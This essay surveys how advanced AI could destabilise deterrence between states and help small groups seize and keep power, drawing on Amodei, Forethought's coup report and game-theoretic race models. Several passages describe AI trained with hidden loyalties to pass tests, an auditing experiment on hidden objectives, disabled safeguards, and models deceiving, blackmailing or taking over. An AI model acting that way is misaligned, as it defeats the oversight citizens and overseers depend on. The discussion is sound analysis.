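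The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the Cold War. MAIM keeps data centres vulnerable so that nobody can make a bid for dominance. Mazarr points out that mutual assured destruction depended on each side's weapons being well protected. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and harden their data centres in case the promise fails. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience. If superintelligence would not let one state dominate, protecting data centres removes a reason for war. But if it would, hardening a data centre could look to a rival like building a missile shield, and the rival might attack before the work was finished.

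Abecassis suggests moving the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can observe these more easily. But states would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI. *AI governance to avoid extinction*, by his colleagues at MIRI, goes further and favours an internationally coordinated halt.

### The record of preventive attacks

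A preventive attack goes further than sabotage. It is an attack made to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Governments have attacked several nuclear programmes and considered attacking others.

| Target | What happened | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack but decided against it | Not until October 1964 |
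| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack during a border conflict but did not carry it out | Yes, a small arsenal |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | No |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor under construction | No |
| Iran, about 2007–2010 | Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | No |

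None of the countries that suffered these attacks could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attacks on nuclear-armed states' nuclear infrastructure have happened during wars already under way, as when Ukraine raided Russian bomber bases. Kimball says India hit nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, and he warns that autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by hitting such targets. The United States and China, the two leading AI states, both have nuclear weapons, so attacking either one's data centres would be much riskier than the raids on Iraq and Syria.

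Successful raids have also had mixed results. The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that the Israeli attack led Iraq to begin a determined and secret weapons programme. After the attacks on Iran in June 2025, international inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An attack on data centres could likewise lead a rival to hide what remained of its AI programme, making it harder for the attacker to judge how close the rival was to superintelligence.

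In 1964, President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their restraint is somewhat encouraging, but a few Chinese bombs would not have threatened America's ability to retaliate. A government that expected to lose its entire deterrent would have much more at stake.

### When waiting stops being safe

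Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a simple model of this choice. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a probability *π* of disarming its rival and winning a prize worth *V*. If it fails, it suffers retaliation costing *D*. Acting costs *I* in either case. If the state waits, deterrence holds and it neither gains nor loses. A strike therefore pays only if:

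V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than about 12. If retaliation were ten times as destructive, the prize would have to exceed 112. Greater destruction therefore makes a strike less attractive, as deterrence theory predicts. Better technology makes a strike more attractive by raising the chance of success. With *D* at 100, an increase from 50 to 99 per cent cuts the required prize from 102 to about 2.

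Tan then applies the same reasoning to a race in which two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Here *π* is the chance that the system is safe, *V* is the value of winning the race and *D* is the harm each state suffers if the system causes a global catastrophe. A state that waits does not escape the catastrophe, because its rival deploys instead. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

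- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- waiting: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when the state compares them. The state deploys whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, which is about 1.1 with the same numbers. If the prize is worth 5, the expected payoff is −6.5 for deploying and −10 for waiting. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, but each prefers to go first. Tan calls the range of prize values where this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 1.1 to 12, or to 112 if *D* rises to 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore deters no one, and states knowingly take a bad gamble in more cases.

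A state that thinks its own systems are safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose an unsafe system would cause 100 units of harm, and the state gives its own system a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 per cent. Going first then reduces the expected harm from 20 units to 10, so the state would deploy even if going first brought no other benefit.

Most of this result comes from the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the first state waits. Suppose the chance is *q* instead. The state should then deploy only if:

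V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

This gives Tan's race when *q* is 1 and the nuclear formula when *q* is 0. With a prize of 5, the state deploys only if it thinks its rival is more than 65 per cent likely to do so. Restraint can therefore survive if each government has good reason to think the other will also hold back. In 2025, Lisa Abraham and two RAND colleagues modelled states choosing whether to race at all, and similarly found that cooperation can be stable if the danger from AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

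Information about the rival could raise or lower *q*. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while both states are far from AGI. But a state that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush to deploy an unsafe system first. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on openness to prevent panic. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits.

The same change can undermine nuclear deterrence. A government that expects to lose its deterrent no longer thinks waiting is safe. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival will come to dominate it, and counts domination as a loss of 50, compared with 100 for nuclear retaliation. Waiting then has an expected loss of 25. A first strike with a 90 per cent chance of success has an expected loss of 11, even if the attacker gains nothing, so striking looks better.

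However, the state that fears for its deterrent is usually the one behind in AI, so it is unlikely to be able to disarm the leader. A strike with a 10 per cent chance of success has an expected loss of 91, and waiting is much better. An attack on the leader's AI programme is the more plausible danger. If the attack had a 50 per cent chance of preventing domination, it would be worthwhile as long as the risk of causing a nuclear war was below about 11.5 per cent. If the chance of preventing domination were only 10 per cent, the acceptable risk would fall to 1.5 per cent. Doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a rival are therefore also reasons to expect restraint.

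### Why a war may still be unlikely

In 2025, Zachary Burdette and three RAND colleagues published "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Judging by the numbers above, a preventive attack seems hard to justify. Leaders would have to believe that the rival was about to gain a decisive and lasting lead, that an attack could prevent this, and that the rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. If they doubted any of these, waiting or catching up would usually look better.

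Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. New discoveries will need testing and new products will need factories, so many advantages will take years to appear. There would then be no single moment when a government had a clear reason to attack. He says American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

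Hendrycks and Khoja think this calm depends on AI companies being wrong about automated research, which most leading companies plan to pursue. AI is speeding up its own development, but people still make many of the important research decisions, so the evidence so far doesn't fully support either side. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI could be more dangerous than the race itself. In that period, governments would have to rely on estimates of what their rivals could soon do.

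Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a single breakthrough could make one side fear strategic defeat. A government with more warning can do more to protect its arsenal before it considers an attack. A sudden discovery in a rival's laboratory would leave a government with the faster and more dangerous options, such as launch on warning or an attack on the laboratory.

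## How could AI help one person or a small group seize and keep a country?

A dictator who leaves other nuclear powers alone has little to fear from their weapons. The main limit on such rulers has been their need for other people's help. Soldiers have to fire, police have to make arrests and officials have to collect taxes, and any of them can refuse. AI could do much of this work instead, which might make it easier for a few people to take power and harder for anyone to remove them.

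### The power to refuse

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, the German government fled, and a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The soldiers were slow to use force, and within three hours 190 members had got inside and voted to lift the decree. The court that later removed Yoon from office credited this partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

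A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If each participant has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing or leaking the plan, the chance that nobody does is about 90 per cent for a plot that needs five people, but less than 2 per cent for one that needs 200 (0.98²⁰⁰).

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so refusal to follow orders can spread quickly or not at all. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the troops went in and killed hundreds of people or more. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable protection, but Amodei fears that AI would remove it altogether. He lists autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice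 as tools that could do this.

### Weapons that follow orders

Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around. Following everyone would be very expensive. If a drone can fly for half an hour and then needs an hour to recharge, a government would need three drones for each person. Following all 340 million Americans would take about a billion drones, which would cost about $500 billion at an illustrative price of $500 each, not counting repairs.

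A ruler would need far fewer drones than that. Phones and cameras already show where most people are, so he could send drones only to the places where crowds gathered. To seize power, he might need only enough to hold the parliament, the broadcasters and the main military bases in the capital for a few days.

Amodei acknowledges that the drones used in the war in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. Fully autonomous drones would still need people to build, load and repair them, at least until robots could do that work. Those people could strike, but a factory strike would do little to stop drones the government already had.

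Some units in a human army may refuse an illegal order while others obey it, but if one AI model controlled every drone, either all of them would obey or none would. How developers train that model, and who can retrain it, would then matter as much as the loyalty of the officer corps does now.

### Surveillance

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16 million people. With AI, a government could monitor far more people at far lower cost. An adult speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, or nearly 6 million a year. If a model could process a million words for 20 cents, analysing everything a person said would cost a little over a dollar a year. Recording it all would cost more, though most people already carry a phone with a microphone.

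Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to break into almost any computer system and make sense of what it finds there. It could then list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never openly said so.

Errors would limit the value of such a list. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million adults are plotting against the government. A system that identifies 99 per cent of plotters, and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of everyone else, would name about 4,950 plotters and 500,000 innocent people. A cruel ruler might punish them all, but he would need many police and would make enemies of half a million families. If he used the same system on 500 senior officials, five of whom were plotting, it would name about ten people, and he could dismiss them all. Surveillance may therefore protect a ruler better against his colleagues than against the public.

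The best evidence on AI and protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. Its data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

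Places that buy cameras may differ from other places in many ways, so comparing them directly could mislead. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead. People protest more in good weather, whatever their government has bought, but good weather increased unrest less where the authorities had more facial-recognition AI. The companies that won contracts to supply this technology also went on to develop more new products, so repression helped the industry that supplied its tools.

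These results show that existing technology can reduce protest, which is far less than what Amodei fears. The study measured how often local unrest occurred, not whether the government could have survived a national revolt, and human police still had to act on what the cameras recorded. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras. Police later used phone data to trace some of them, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

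### Propaganda

Amodei thinks a personal AI agent that learned about someone over years could shape all of that person's opinions. He says it could probably brainwash most people.

Experiments show that AI can persuade, though on a much smaller scale. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with a model and rated their agreement with a statement about it. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive versions made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. This counts against Amodei's emphasis on personal knowledge, although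 a short experiment can't reproduce a relationship that lasts for years.

Changing one's mind about a single issue is also a much smaller step than accepting a dictatorship, and the participants were free to ignore the AI and hear other views.

A ruler could use censorship and intimidation to get obedience even if AI never became good at changing minds. In 2015 the political scientist Haifeng Huang published a survey of Chinese students in which those who knew the government's propaganda best were no happier with the government, but were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

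### Better advice for dictators

The last tool Amodei describes is a "virtual Bismarck", an AI adviser on diplomacy, war and economic policy that could also work out how best to use the other three. Bad decisions have ended many dictatorships, so better advice could help a dictator stay in power.

In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800. He found that in more than two-thirds of them, rulers lost power through mistakes they made while trying to prevent democracy. Chile's Augusto Pinochet lost a 1988 plebiscite that he had expected to win. Argentina's generals invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, were defeated, and had to allow elections the next year.

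A good adviser might have warned against both decisions. But the ruler would still have to listen, and some mistakes come from pride or rivalries within the government rather than poor analysis. AI advice would also help the ruler's opponents if they could get it.

### Three ways to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes how a small group could use such tools to overthrow a government, including an established democracy. They use "AI-enabled coup" to mean an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI replaces the human cooperation that plotters once needed. They identify three things that would make one more likely.

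**AI loyal to one leader.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his instructions. Each replacement might be lawful and save money. He would not need to give an illegal order until few people remained who could refuse it. The AI systems would not have an officer's sworn loyalty to a constitution or a country unless someone built it in.

**AI with hidden loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person. The army or the civil service might then buy and use the model without knowing about this loyalty. If the company used the model to help develop its successors, the loyalty could spread to many later systems.

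Inspectors can find some hidden aims. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. A buyer who can only talk to a model may therefore have little chance of finding a hidden loyalty. The test was also limited because the hidden objective was fairly harmless and nobody had used a more advanced AI to help conceal it.

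**Exclusive access to the best AI.** The head of a company, or an official who controlled a government project, could use a powerful system before anyone else had it and switch off its safeguards. The system could then do the work of a very large staff in planning, weapons design, hacking and persuasion. If AI speeds up AI research, a company's internal models could get further ahead of its public ones, and the rest of society would know less about what it needed to defend against.

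With any of these advantages, plotters could take control of the existing armed forces, build a new force in automated factories, or dismantle courts and elections step by step. Dismantling courts and elections needs the least new technology, because elected leaders have already done it in several countries without AI. Building a new force needs the most, and the factories would be hard to hide.

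The three advantages also depend on AI that can replace most of the people a coup requires. Current systems do poorly at work that needs judgement, and few armies would let one run a military base. But plotters could prepare well before then by placing a system loyal to them inside the armed forces and waiting until later versions had more control.

### Presidents, generals and chief executives

The people best placed to attempt a coup would start with different advantages.

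| Would-be ruler | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state or government | Legal authority over the army and police, and the power to buy and deploy AI openly | Needs AI developers to supply systems that obey one person |
| Military officer | Direct control of weapons and bases | Usually lacks the skill to train or alter advanced models |
| Leader of an AI company | Can train hidden loyalties into a model and use the best systems first | Has no army and no legal authority |

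*Drawn from the argument of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.*

A head of state has the easiest start, since many people would obey him at first without thinking they were joining a coup. He could also use an emergency or a foreign threat as a legal excuse. Amodei worries that democratic governments might get around the safeguards that normally keep them from using soldiers and spies on their own citizens, because AI tools need so few operators.

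Company leaders are much further from being able to seize a country. Amodei, who leads an AI company, points out that most of what a company would need to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He still thinks AI companies could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. The most dangerous possibility may be an alliance in which a president supplies the authority and a company supplies the obedient machines, because each mainly lacks what the other has. But each would have to trust the other not to take all the power.

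### How dictatorships have ended

A would-be dictator has to keep a country as well as seize it. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) argues that every dictator faces threats from the population he rules and from the elites he rules with. The elites have been much more dangerous. About two-thirds of the dictators who ruled between 1946 and 2008 lost power by irregular means, rather than in more orderly ways such as retirement or natural death. Svolik established how 303 of the irregular removals happened.

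| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% | Watching officials, and replacing the troops that plotters would need |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Finding organisers early, and using force without soldiers |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | Propaganda, and an economy less dependent on workers |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Better surveillance, and fewer human bodyguards |
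| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Stronger armed forces |

*Numbers from Svolik. The last column applies the tools that Amodei describes.*

Suppose a dictator has a 5 per cent chance of forcible removal each year, divided among causes in the same proportions. He would last about 20 years on average. If AI prevented every coup, the yearly chance would fall to about 1.6 per cent and his average rule would lengthen to about 60 years. If it also prevented uprisings and public pressure, the chance would be 0.6 per cent and the average almost 170 years. If AI prevented everything except foreign intervention, a dictator who did not die naturally would have about a 7 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

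The calculation assumes that preventing one way a regime can end does not make the others more likely. But people who could no longer protest might turn to assassination, and neighbours might be more willing to invade. The calculation still shows how much a ruler would gain from stopping coups alone, and that a regime would need to prevent almost every possible ending to last many centuries.

Foreign invasion is already close to impossible where the dictator has nuclear weapons, since no foreign army has ever removed the ruler of a nuclear-armed state. The remaining threats to such a dictator are almost all domestic, and AI could do the most to reduce those.

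Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded every collapse of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. About half of the regime changes they studied replaced one autocracy with another. AI that stopped coups would therefore prevent many changes of ruler that would have done little for the public, but it would also protect the worst dictators from the people most able to remove them.

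### The problem of succession

Even a ruler who survives every plot will eventually die, and the economist Bryan Caplan regards this as the main weakness of totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life. In the announcement of his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan (2005) noted that killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and that China became much freer after Mao. He asked whether totalitarianism was bound to be short-lived or had failed by accident, through mistakes that later rulers could learn to avoid.

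Caplan (2010) blames the Soviet collapse on the choice of successors, arguing that Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to keep power and that Stalin would have held on by killing a few million people. This leaves out the failing economy and the national movements in the Soviet republics, which a more brutal leader would also have had to overcome. Caplan also notes that totalitarian states had to let their future leaders see the outside world to keep up with it, and that some of those leaders came to doubt the system. AI could change this. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave no outside world to compare with.

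A ruler's death is less dangerous to his regime than Caplan's argument may suggest. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in 2016 that 79 dictators had died in office since 1946, and that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and has outlasted the Soviet Union. Caplan's argument works better as a claim about slow change, because a regime rarely collapses when its leader dies but may soften under each new one.

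Caplan (2008) estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork.

### Could AI preserve a regime for ever?

AI might remove the need for a successor. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that a sufficiently dominant institution in a society with AGI could keep the same goals for millions of years, and possibly much longer. Political scientists and philosophers use the term "lock-in" for a political order so well protected that it can last for a very long time.

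One argument is that a digital system can store a detailed description of someone's values, or even a whole AI trained on them, without losing any information. AI systems that reliably pursued those values could then run the government, with no ambition or doubts of their own. If that government also controlled most of the world's economic and military power, no outsider could overthrow it. When a new question arose, officials could restart an unchanged copy of the original AI and ask how its values applied.

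Copying makes the storage very reliable. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its instructions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, and corrects any damaged copy by comparing it with the others. It loses the correct version only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which happens about once in 3,400 years. With seven copies, at least four would have to fail in the same year, which happens about once in 3 million years. A human dynasty has no similar way to check whether an heir still shares the founder's goals.

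However, copying an AI also copies its mistakes. If the original AI misunderstood the ruler, every copy would share the misunderstanding, and comparing them would not reveal it. The founder would also have to write instructions for a world he could not foresee. And the argument assumes that the institution has already defeated all its rivals, so it does not describe a dictatorship in one country, which would still have to compete with other countries.

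Some who take lock-in seriously consider the case for it thin. Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he counted this among the weakest points in his series of essays. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Even a much shorter lock-in would be a serious danger, because a dictatorship that lasted two centuries instead of two decades would be a disaster for everyone who lived under it.

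### Bad information and disobedient machines

Dictators often make poor decisions because people are afraid to tell them the truth. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin describe in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* how this can get worse over time. Repression makes losing power more dangerous for the ruler, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. Then nobody who knows better can stop a disastrous decision, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union.

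Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in "Spirals of Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that AI could make it even harder for a dictator to learn what is happening in his country. AI systems learn from data, and in a dictatorship people censor what they write and officials falsify their reports. A system's output may therefore wrongly indicate that the ruler's policies are popular. He may then act on that error, and the results become part of the next round of data. Democracies have elections and a free press to correct such errors.

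This objection is strong against systems that learn mainly from public posts and official statistics, but weaker against the AI that Amodei describes, which could read private messages and compare official figures with satellite images or electricity use. A ruler could also ask it questions that no minister would dare to answer honestly. The honesty of its answers would depend on how his officials had trained it, and they might be afraid to build a machine that criticised him. Even a badly informed dictator can keep power, though, as Mao's government did through a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

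A ruler might also fail to control the AI. Amodei writes that existing models have shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and that training them is closer to growing something than to building it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotter would make it very easy for AI systems to seize power themselves. The plotter would have to trust them with the takeover and could not easily use people to keep them in check.

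The risk that the AI systems would take control themselves should make a sensible plotter hesitate, but it should not reassure anyone else much, because the country could still lose its freedom to the machines. The risk would also deter only those who believed in it, and a person willing to attempt a coup may be unusually confident of staying in charge.

Citizens, journalists and courts could also use AI to spot illegal orders, expose false claims and organise more quickly. Amodei replies that ordinary people will not have systems as powerful as the government's, and a government or company can cut off access to any model that runs in its datacentres. People could run smaller models on their own computers, but they would still need a network to organise. In November 2019 Iran shut down most of its internet for about a week while its security forces killed hundreds of protesters. Widely available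 AI would therefore help most before a coup, while courts and networks still worked.

### Safeguards inside democracies

Amodei wants to ban democratic governments' domestic use of two of the four tools he describes, mass surveillance and mass propaganda, which he considers entirely illegitimate. The Fourth Amendment already restricts searches in the United States, but he thinks it would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation held in public. Sorting through the recordings used to be impractical, but AI would make it easy. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

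American agencies have also bought location records from data brokers that they would otherwise have needed a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed a bill against this in 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. The European Union's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the most likely to be used in a coup.

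Autonomous weapons and strategic advice are harder cases, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. Amodei mainly fears that too few people will have "fingers on the button", and he suggests giving branches of government other than the executive some direct oversight. Suppose each of five officials has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving an illegal order. If only one particular official has to approve it, the chance is 20 per cent. If three of the five must agree, it falls to about 6 per cent. Requiring more officials to agree gives no protection if the president can appoint all of them.

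Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI developers and governments to agree that no AI system will help with a coup, and that military and government systems will put the law above any individual's orders. If this worked, it would restore something like the soldier's power to refuse, in every copy of a system at once.

Designing an AI system to refuse illegal orders would be hard, because people often disagree about what is legal during a crisis. On the night South Korea's president declared martial law, such a system would have had to decide within minutes whether his decree was valid. A system that refused too readily could leave a country undefended, and one that judged for itself when to disobey would again raise the fear of uncontrolled AI. A leader who controlled the developers could also order them to retrain the system to obey.

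The three therefore also recommend checks on the people who build and own the systems. Independent auditors would test models for hidden loyalties, and the Anthropic experiment suggests they would need access to the training data as well as the finished model. Companies would record and restrict how their own staff used the most capable systems, so that no executive could use one secretly. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products for propaganda.

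Buying military AI from several companies would limit the damage if one of them had tampered with its models. With three suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one company's model might reach only a third of the force. But more suppliers would also give foreign governments more places to steal a model from. A single national project would be easier to guard against spies, but it would give whoever ran it exclusive access to the most powerful AI in the country.

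## Would a balance of power between states prevent dictatorship?

A balance of power between states could stop any one government from ruling the world but still leave most people living under dictators. If several states have powerful AI and none can conquer the others, each can still use its AI to control its own population. Amodei expects such governments to be very hard to overthrow, because their people would have no powerful AI of their own. Preventing dictatorship within a country also requires a balance of power inside that country.

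### Orwell's prediction

Amodei compares such a world to the three blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. George Orwell had sketched the idea behind them in *You and the Atomic Bomb* (1945), shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima. He thought that complex weapons make the strong stronger, while simple ones give "claws to the weak". He predicted that the bomb would take away ordinary people's power to revolt and make the states that owned it militarily equal. Two or three "monstrous super-states" would divide the world in a permanent "cold war".

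The superpowers did avoid fighting each other directly, but their people did not lose the power to revolt. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that Orwell did not foresee the collapse of a super-state. The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons kept foreign armies out, but its government could hardly use them on a crowd in Moscow. Hardliners who attempted a coup there in August 1991 needed soldiers to storm the parliament building, and the special forces refused. Armed drones and AI surveillance would work against both foreign armies and domestic crowds, so they fit Orwell's prediction better than nuclear weapons did.

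The blocs might not stay at peace. In the novel, the three powers stop using nuclear weapons after an atomic war convinces them that a few more bombs would destroy organised society. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6* finds this restraint implausible because the same leaders were reckless enough to start the war.

### How foreign rivals have restrained rulers

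Competition between states has sometimes forced rulers to treat their people better. Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers who needed money and men for war had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon crushed its army. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30.

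Rival states also give people somewhere to go. Roughly 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere.

But foreign competition has made some rulers harsher. In 1931 Stalin justified brutal industrialisation by warning that the Soviet Union had ten years to catch up with the advanced countries or be crushed. A ruler facing foreign competition benefits from getting more out of the population, and can do so through coercion as well as concessions.

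AI could remove much of the reason to make concessions. If workers produce 60 per cent of a country's output and repression makes them a fifth less productive, the country loses 12 per cent of its output, which could matter in a long contest with a freer rival. If AI and robots did most of the work and people produced only 5 per cent of output, the same repression would reduce output by just 1 per cent. A government with autonomous weapons would not need its citizens as soldiers either. Foreign competition might even push it to replace human workers faster, since a state that kept people in jobs that machines did better would fall behind.

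Oil states are the closest existing comparison, because their governments can pay for an army without taxing most of the population. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive even when a government does not depend on taxpayers, but AI would also replace the soldiers and officials who make those institutions work.

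*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they rule by threatening people and cannot frighten a machine into confessing or complying. They would also have growing numbers of unemployed citizens with good reason to be angry. This is a serious problem for a ruler whose AI is unreliable. But if the AI obeys him, he does not need to frighten it, and unemployed citizens cannot pressure him by going on strike.

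### The double role of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons protect whoever governs the state that owns them. They make it extremely dangerous to invade either France or North Korea. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

If AI made nuclear weapons obsolete, democracies would lose their protection from conquest and dictatorships their protection from outside pressure. However, a state that could destroy or block its rivals' weapons would still have its own. A democracy in that position could overthrow dictatorships or force them to reform, while a dictatorship could conquer democracies, including the many that have no nuclear weapons and rely on American promises of protection.

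Foreign powers have rarely removed dictators, so most dictators have had more to fear from coups than from invasion. If AI prevented coups and uprisings, invasion would be one of the few dangers left. A nuclear deterrent that kept working would guard against it, and could help an AI dictatorship last much longer.

Amodei wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure against powerful AI, although he doubts that anyone can know which defences would work. Russia and China could do the same, which would also protect their governments. Taking that risk still seems better than risking a world dictatorship, which would leave no free countries for people to flee to or get help from.

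### A coup in the leading state

If a democracy could disarm every rival, the rest of the world's safety would depend on that democracy's constitution holding. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system uses it to override all existing political and military authority. Plotters who took over a state that could already dominate the world would not have to build up a military or defeat foreign powers.

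Hitler became chancellor of Germany, then a democracy, in January 1933 and had dictatorial powers by the end of March. He then spent more than six years rearming before he invaded Poland, and a coalition of other great powers was still strong enough to defeat him. Someone who seized a state that had already neutralised its rivals' arsenals would not need years to rearm, and there might be no coalition strong enough to defeat them.

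Suppose a democracy with powerful AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently becoming a dictatorship. If one such democracy dominates the world, the chance of world dictatorship within 50 years is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If there are three equal blocs instead, all democracies at first and with independent risks, the chance that at least one becomes a dictatorship over the same period is about 78 per cent. The chance that all three end up as dictatorships is about 6 per cent, or 16 per cent if one of them was a dictatorship from the start.

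On average, the same share of humanity ends up under dictatorship whether there is one dominant democracy or three democratic blocs. But a balance of power makes it much less likely that everyone ends up under dictatorship, and a bloc that stays free might help the others recover. In practice, the blocs' risks of becoming dictatorships would probably not be independent, because they would use similar technology and could copy each other's methods of control.

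The leading state might not need a war to make its position permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a country or company with a temporary lead could file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape international rules in its own favour. In the extreme case, they write, one country, company or even person could end up with almost all global power.

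### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei thinks the best protection against world dictatorship is for democracies to get and stay ahead in AI. In his earlier essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he hoped democracies could turn their AI superiority into a durable advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991".

Amodei does not believe that everyone will agree to stop developing AI. He argues that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He thinks denying China chips and chipmaking equipment could slow it down by a few years. He rejects the argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology, because he thinks China is determined to build its own chip industry anyway and sales would only help it in the meantime.

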